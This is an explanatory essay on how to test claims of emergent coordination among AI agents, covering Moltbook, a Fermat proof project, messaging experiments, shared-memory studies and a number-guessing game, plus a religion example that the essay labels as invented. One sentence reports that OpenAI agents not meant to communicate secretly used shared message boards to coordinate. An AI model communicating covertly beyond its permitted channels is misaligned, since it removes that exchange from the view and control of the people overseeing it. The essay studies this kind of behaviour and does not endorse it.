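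The number of agents is a poor guide to how much they coordinate, since thousands could make separate attempts until one succeeds. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine, the company's mathematicians directed them. Judging how much those agents relied on one another would require a record of their exchanges like the one from the Fermat project.

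### What Moltbook lacks

The Fermat agents and many of the agents on Moltbook are language models of the same general kind, and both groups can read what their fellow agents write. The lack of cooperation on Moltbook therefore doesn't show that such models can't cooperate. People don't have to arrange the cooperation, either. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that in 2026 OpenAI agents that weren't meant to communicate used shared message boards to exchange tips and coordinate their work.

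Coordination seems to depend on whether the agents share a task, whether they can tell when they are succeeding, and whether a message can save its reader any work.

| Setting | Shared task | Feedback on success | What a message can save its reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | None | Votes, with little effect on later posts | Usually nothing |
| Fantasy game | One game | Whether code merges, but not whether the game is good | Writing code that will conflict |
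| Search for flaws | A set of real flaws | Peer review and the arbiter's decision | Repeating someone else's search |
| Fermat proof | One theorem | Lean accepts or rejects each proof | Proving a lemma again, or trying to prove a false one |

A Fermat agent that reads "this lemma is false, and here is a counterexample" can stop working on the lemma. A Moltbook agent that reads a post about waking up with no memories can agree or write something similar, but the post gives it nothing to do differently afterward. Replying is optional in both places, but only the Fermat agent might waste work by not reading the message. The word *isnad* was an exception on Moltbook, and it may have spread partly because it named a way to check whether an add-on was safe to install, which was a practical problem for many agents there.

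The fantasy game suggests that a shared task and a forum aren't enough. The agents could see whether their code merged, and the newer models got better at merging, but they got no feedback on whether the game was fun. Feedback on each step can also be insufficient when nobody can measure progress toward the goal. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public project in which agents work on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. After about twenty hours, Lean had verified that 457 of the agents' lemmas were correct, but Maier argues that this doesn't show the answer is any closer.

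These settings also differ in ownership. One organization ran each team, chose its models and paid for its tokens, while Moltbook's agents belong to thousands of owners who want different things. An agent whose owner wants entertaining posts has little reason to spend money on a stranger's problem. Researchers could separate these explanations by opening a Moltbook community around a broken program and a set of tests that any agent can run. If agents with different owners began to divide the repairs and build on one another's fixes, then what they had lacked was a task. Hiding the test results from a second, similar community would show how much the feedback mattered.

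## How can a claim of emergence be tested?

The most common error is to treat agreement as evidence of influence. Suppose a model running alone picks option A 90 percent of the time and option B otherwise. Two copies with no contact will both pick A 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both pick B 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they will agree 82 percent of the time. Only agreement above that figure suggests influence. Unanimity in a larger group can look more impressive, but it can also happen by chance, since ten isolated copies will all pick A in about 35 percent of trials.

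Whether chance could explain the result also depends on the sample size. With 100 pairs, the agreement rate typically varies by about 4 points by chance, so 86 percent would be unremarkable. With 1,000 pairs, it varies by about 1.2 points, so 86 percent would be unlikely to be due to chance.

Even then, contact may not be the cause. Suppose every copy picks A on 80 percent of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Each copy still picks A 90 percent of the time overall, but two isolated copies now agree 90 percent of the time. A researcher therefore has to compare agents that can see each other with isolated agents answering the same questions. Influence can also push agreement below the baseline, for example when two agents divide a job between them.

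### Controls and what they rule out

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Trace who wrote or prompted each message, and what the agent had read | Human authorship, one owner with many accounts, influence from posts the agent never saw |
| Run the same agents alone | Shared training, and changes that come from writing at length |
| Replay the exchange with other agents' messages shuffled or replaced | The possibility that any text would have had the same effect |
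| Repeat from the same start | A lucky or unlucky run |
| Reword the setting | A response to one phrase or to a suggested role |
| Swap the model | A habit of one model |
| Check what the agents do afterward | Talk that changes nothing |

On an open forum, the first check is whether a person wrote the posts, because the other controls are of little use if one did. Li used posting intervals for this, but they are much weaker evidence than the agent's private files and a log of what it had read.

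#### Running the agents alone

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) assigned 25 agents opinions on a contested subject, such as abortion or immigration, and had them exchange arguments for ten rounds. For every discussion, they also ran the same agents alone, each seeing only its own earlier text. They scored opinions from −1 to 1 and measured diversity by the variance of the scores, which is zero when all agents hold the same opinion.

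Average variance fell from 0.57 to 0.11 in the groups and to 0.32 among the isolated agents, so more than half of the groups' loss would have happened without any discussion. The groups still ended less diverse than the isolated agents in 98 of 108 runs, which is good evidence that discussion reduced diversity further.

Nearly all of the isolated agents' loss came between the first and second rounds. The first prompt told each agent to match the strength of its wording to its assigned opinion and later prompts did not, which may explain the loss. Without the solo runs, this artefact of the setup would have looked like persuasion.

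An isolated agent should also write as much as an agent in a group. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of a model discuss a budget for 30 rounds and answer a personality questionnaire before and after. They also tested copies that had the same private briefings but no conversation. Summed over five traits, the answers of the copies that talked shifted by 0.92 and 0.91 points more in the two scenarios tried.

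But copies that wrote alone for the same number of turns shifted by 0.69 and 0.71 points more, about three-quarters of the effect. The remaining 0.2 points or so could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Writing at length explains most, and perhaps all, of the effect that the paper's title attributes to social interaction.

In a simulator, running agents alone can also reveal effects that the software creates. In *The Contagion Tensor*, Liu (2026) measured how far agents' outputs departed from an even spread. Groups working with images scored 1.40 times the baseline, but the ratio fell to 0.87 when Liu switched off a module that added noise to image outputs. With the module on, agents that couldn't communicate scored about 1.5, so a high score didn't require communication.

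#### Changing what the agents read

In a replay, a researcher changes a message in a recorded exchange and has the model make its next choice again. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) studied pairs of small models playing repeated games with two possible moves. Players switched moves between rounds 18.9 percent of the time when each could send a one-sentence message before moving, and 63.8 percent of the time without messages.

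The researchers then replaced only the latest message and calculated how often the model would be expected to switch. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the effects compared with no message were:

| Text in place of the latest message | Change in expected switching |
|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 points lower |
| The agent's own message, labeled as the partner's | 13.1 points lower |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 points lower |
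| Unrelated text, labeled as the partner's | 8.2 points higher |

The agent's own words worked as well as the partner's, as long as they were labeled as the partner's. The message had an effect, but it didn't need to contain anything the agent couldn't have written itself. This isn't surprising when both players are copies of one model.

A replay that removes only one message can also miss influence that builds up over several messages. For Granite 3.3 8B, allowing messages reduced switching by 73.5 points over whole games, but removing only the latest message made almost no difference.

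Two other experiments separate the effect of a message's label from the effect of its content. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), relabeling another agent's response as the receiving agent's own, without changing a word, shifted the odds between competing answers by a factor of about two to four. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reversed a message's conclusion but kept its evidence citations and step-by-step format. In all 11 tests, making a right conclusion wrong lowered the receiver's accuracy and correcting a wrong one restored it, opposite effects that distraction alone would not produce.

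The most decisive test is to close the channel between the agents. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents complementary halves of an arithmetic problem and gave two other agents unrelated problems. Each agent could save notes in a store. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and didn't mention other agents, but all four shared it. In two independently built versions of the experiment, the pair solved the problem in 49 and 47 of 50 runs. When the researchers made each agent's store private and left everything else the same, the pair never solved it.

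Researchers can't do this on Moltbook, so they shuffle the record instead, as Li and colleagues did with vote scores. If the real record differs from the shuffled one, the real one isn't random, but its cause is still unknown. For example, Hou and Ji found that Moltbook's network divides into communities more sharply than randomly rewired versions do. Friendships between agents could produce that, but so could shared owners or scripts.

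#### Repeating, rewording and swapping

One run is weak evidence, even if it has no flaws, because a repeat may end differently. Fadel and colleagues ran each combination of model, topic and network three times, and only 8 of the 36 combinations reached the same kind of outcome every time. The parallel worlds that Hashemi and colleagues used for their songs also serve as repeated runs.

Slightly changing the agents' instructions can show what they are responding to. In the shared-store experiment, agents running GPT-6 Astra read one another's notes in all 50 runs. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed an instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting", the agents did so in only one run of 50. They had been following a routine instruction that happened to lead them to a partner's notes, though an observer might have thought they were looking for partners.

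Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, found that different wordings of the same rule about disliking inequality could move a group's contributions in opposite directions. In a simulation of how cooperation spreads, they also found that some rules changed contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did, so copying can't explain those changes.

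Repeating an experiment with a different model shows how widely the result applies. In the original version of the shared-store experiment, agents read another agent's note in 50 of 50 runs with GPT-6 Astra and 40 of 40 with Claude Haiku 4.5, but in 2 of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5 and none of 50 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the training data may include descriptions of the experiment, as in the dispute over the naming game, changing the rules is a better test than changing the model, because different models are trained on much of the same text.

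The remaining control is to look at what agents do after they talk. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) judges whether posting is social by looking for sustained, two-way exchange. This is a useful test of conversation, but two agents can exchange thanks at length without either changing what it does, so a solved problem, a changed file or a payment is better evidence.

### Riedl's number-guessing game

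*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) looks for group behavior in the pattern of the agents' moves. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many agents there are.

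Suppose the target is 55. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, and if they all guess 6, it is 60. Agents that reason identically will go back and forth between the two. They can succeed only by differing, for example if five guess 5 and five guess 6.

Riedl used three prompts, with 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents for each:

- Plain: the rules, the agent's past guesses and their results, and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
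- Persona: the same, plus a paragraph describing a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- Think about others: a persona, plus an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

Any roles that appear under the last prompt are not fully emergent, because the prompt asks for them.

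#### Information found only in a combination

Information here means how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. Suppose you toss two fair coins and want to know whether they match. You learn nothing about this from seeing one coin, because the other is equally likely to match it or not, but seeing both gives you the answer. Researchers call information that exists only in a combination *synergy*. Information is *redundant*, or shared, when either source alone is enough, as when two newspapers report who won an election.

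The information that two sources give about something can be split into four parts:

total = only in the first + only in the second + shared + only in the combination

For the coins, this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1. For the newspapers, it is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 if both teams were equally likely to win.

Riedl recorded whether each guess was relatively high or low, after subtracting an equal share of the target, and looked for synergy in two ways. The pair test takes two agents and measures how much their current guesses, only in combination, predict about their next guesses. The group test uses the group's error, which is the total minus the target:

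score = I(error now; error next) − the sum of I(each agent's guess now; error next)

I stands for information in bits. A positive score means the group's error predicts its own future better than the agents' separate guesses do, even when the information from each guess is added together. The test can miss coordination because the sum counts shared information once for every agent that has it, so ten agents making identical guesses would get a strongly negative score.

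Short records tend to make such measures too high, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled records. Swapping guesses among agents within a round removes any stable roles, and rearranging the rounds removes the order of moves. In some tests, Riedl also subtracted the behavior of simple programs that follow the midpoint rule and ignore one another, because agents that react to the same feedback will show some pattern even without taking one another into account.

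#### What the groups did

The three prompts did not significantly change how often GPT-4.1 groups found the target. On the group test, pooled scores were above the baseline under all three prompts. But only about 3.5 percent of groups individually passed the test at the 5 percent level, fewer than expected by chance, so the pooled result depends on small tendencies added up over 600 groups.

Prompting agents to think about others had its clearest effect on how well their guesses predicted the group's next error. The guesses of three agents together helped predict that error under this prompt, but predicted almost nothing under the other two. Three agents did no better than the best pair among them, so the agents were sharing information rather than producing more of it by combining in larger sets. The same prompt also produced the most groups in which some agents consistently guessed higher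 than others.

In a web summary of the paper, Riedl (2026) credits this prompt with "strong, sustained emergence capacity", which is what the pair test measures. The paper's figures don't clearly support that claim. Only 18 percent of the think-about-others groups passed the pair test, compared with 37 percent of the plain groups and 44 percent of the persona groups.

The ranking also depends on the baseline. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and subtracted the midpoint programs' behavior, only the think-about-others groups showed synergy. With three levels and a simpler correction for trends over time, all groups except those showed synergy. Riedl considers the midpoint programs the stricter baseline, which is reasonable, but the finding isn't settled because it reverses when the correction changes.

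Groups did better when they had both synergy and shared information, though neither predicted success by itself. This makes sense for the game, where agents need a common aim and different guesses. The think-about-others prompt may have improved success by increasing synergy, but the evidence for this was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Personas raised the success rate in all four, by 3 to 20 points. Adding the instruction to think about others lowered it again in three, although some of these differences could be due to chance. Agents running Qwen3 often got stuck in their own reasoning. After learning that 8 was too low and 9 too high, they reread the instructions instead of concluding that the other agents' guesses had changed.

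#### What the measure cannot show

Two coins tossed in separate rooms carry one bit of synergy about whether they match, although neither affects the other, so synergy doesn't prove influence. It also doesn't prove that the group is doing anything useful, since the plain groups had synergy while swinging between too high and too low.

Synergy also can't show intention. Riedl cautions that it doesn't imply sophisticated cognition and can arise in very simple systems. The shared-store experiment has the same limit. In one run, an agent had only half of the answer and saved it because it wanted to keep what it had. Its partner found and used the note, but the first agent had no reason to think anyone else would read it. To test for intention, researchers could tell some agents that a colleague will read their notes and tell others that nobody will. If the notes written for a colleague were more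 helpful, that would be evidence that the agents were writing for a reader.

### A religion founded overnight

The church in this example and all the results below are invented. According to a news report, agents on a forum founded a religion overnight. By morning, 60 accounts have posted about the Church of the Open Window, which has a founder, a daily greeting, and a rule that members must check one another's backups.

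The doctrine itself is poor evidence of emergence, because a faith about memory and backups is about equally likely whether a person wrote it, a model was playing a part, or the agents developed it together. Useful evidence has to be more likely under one explanation than under the others.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human authorship | The founder's owner supplied the doctrine, or one person runs most of the accounts | Private logs show no mention of religion from any owner |
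| Role play | The posts stop when the site is described as a programming forum | The posts continue under a neutral name and feed |
| Shared training | Isolated copies often invent a similar church | Isolated copies almost never do |
| Artefact of the setup | The site's checklist suggests starting a movement, or the count includes duplicates | The pattern remains after researchers change the checklist and remove duplicates |
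| Coordination | Members divide up the backup checks, and this stops when they can't read one another's posts | Members recite the rule but check nothing |

Suppose investigators find that one person runs 40 of the 60 accounts. The church then has at most 21 independent owners behind it. The investigators obtain the files of the other 20 agents, which include the founder's. The founder's owner had told it to "do something interesting" and had not mentioned religion. The owner therefore probably did not dictate the founding post, but that instruction doesn't explain why the other agents joined.

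The investigators next run copies of the 19 other agents with the same files, but with the church removed from the feed. Over many runs, an average of two copies write about religion. All 19 agents did so on the forum, so shared training can't explain most of the posts, and something in the feed must have made a difference.

They then restore the feed but replace the church with an equally popular chess club, keeping the upvotes and the enthusiastic tone. On average, 17 of the 19 agents join the club. The popularity or tone of the posts evidently influenced the agents more than the doctrine did. Hiding the upvotes would show which of the two mattered. If only three agents had joined the club, the religious content would have looked much more important.

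Finally, the investigators look for backup checks and find none. When they show the agents an unrelated feed a week later, the greeting disappears. "Agents copied a popular post" would then describe the episode better than "agents founded a religion". If the agents had kept a list of whose backups needed checking, each taken different names from it, and repaired the files that failed, the repairs would be real coordination, even if a person had written every word of the doctrine.
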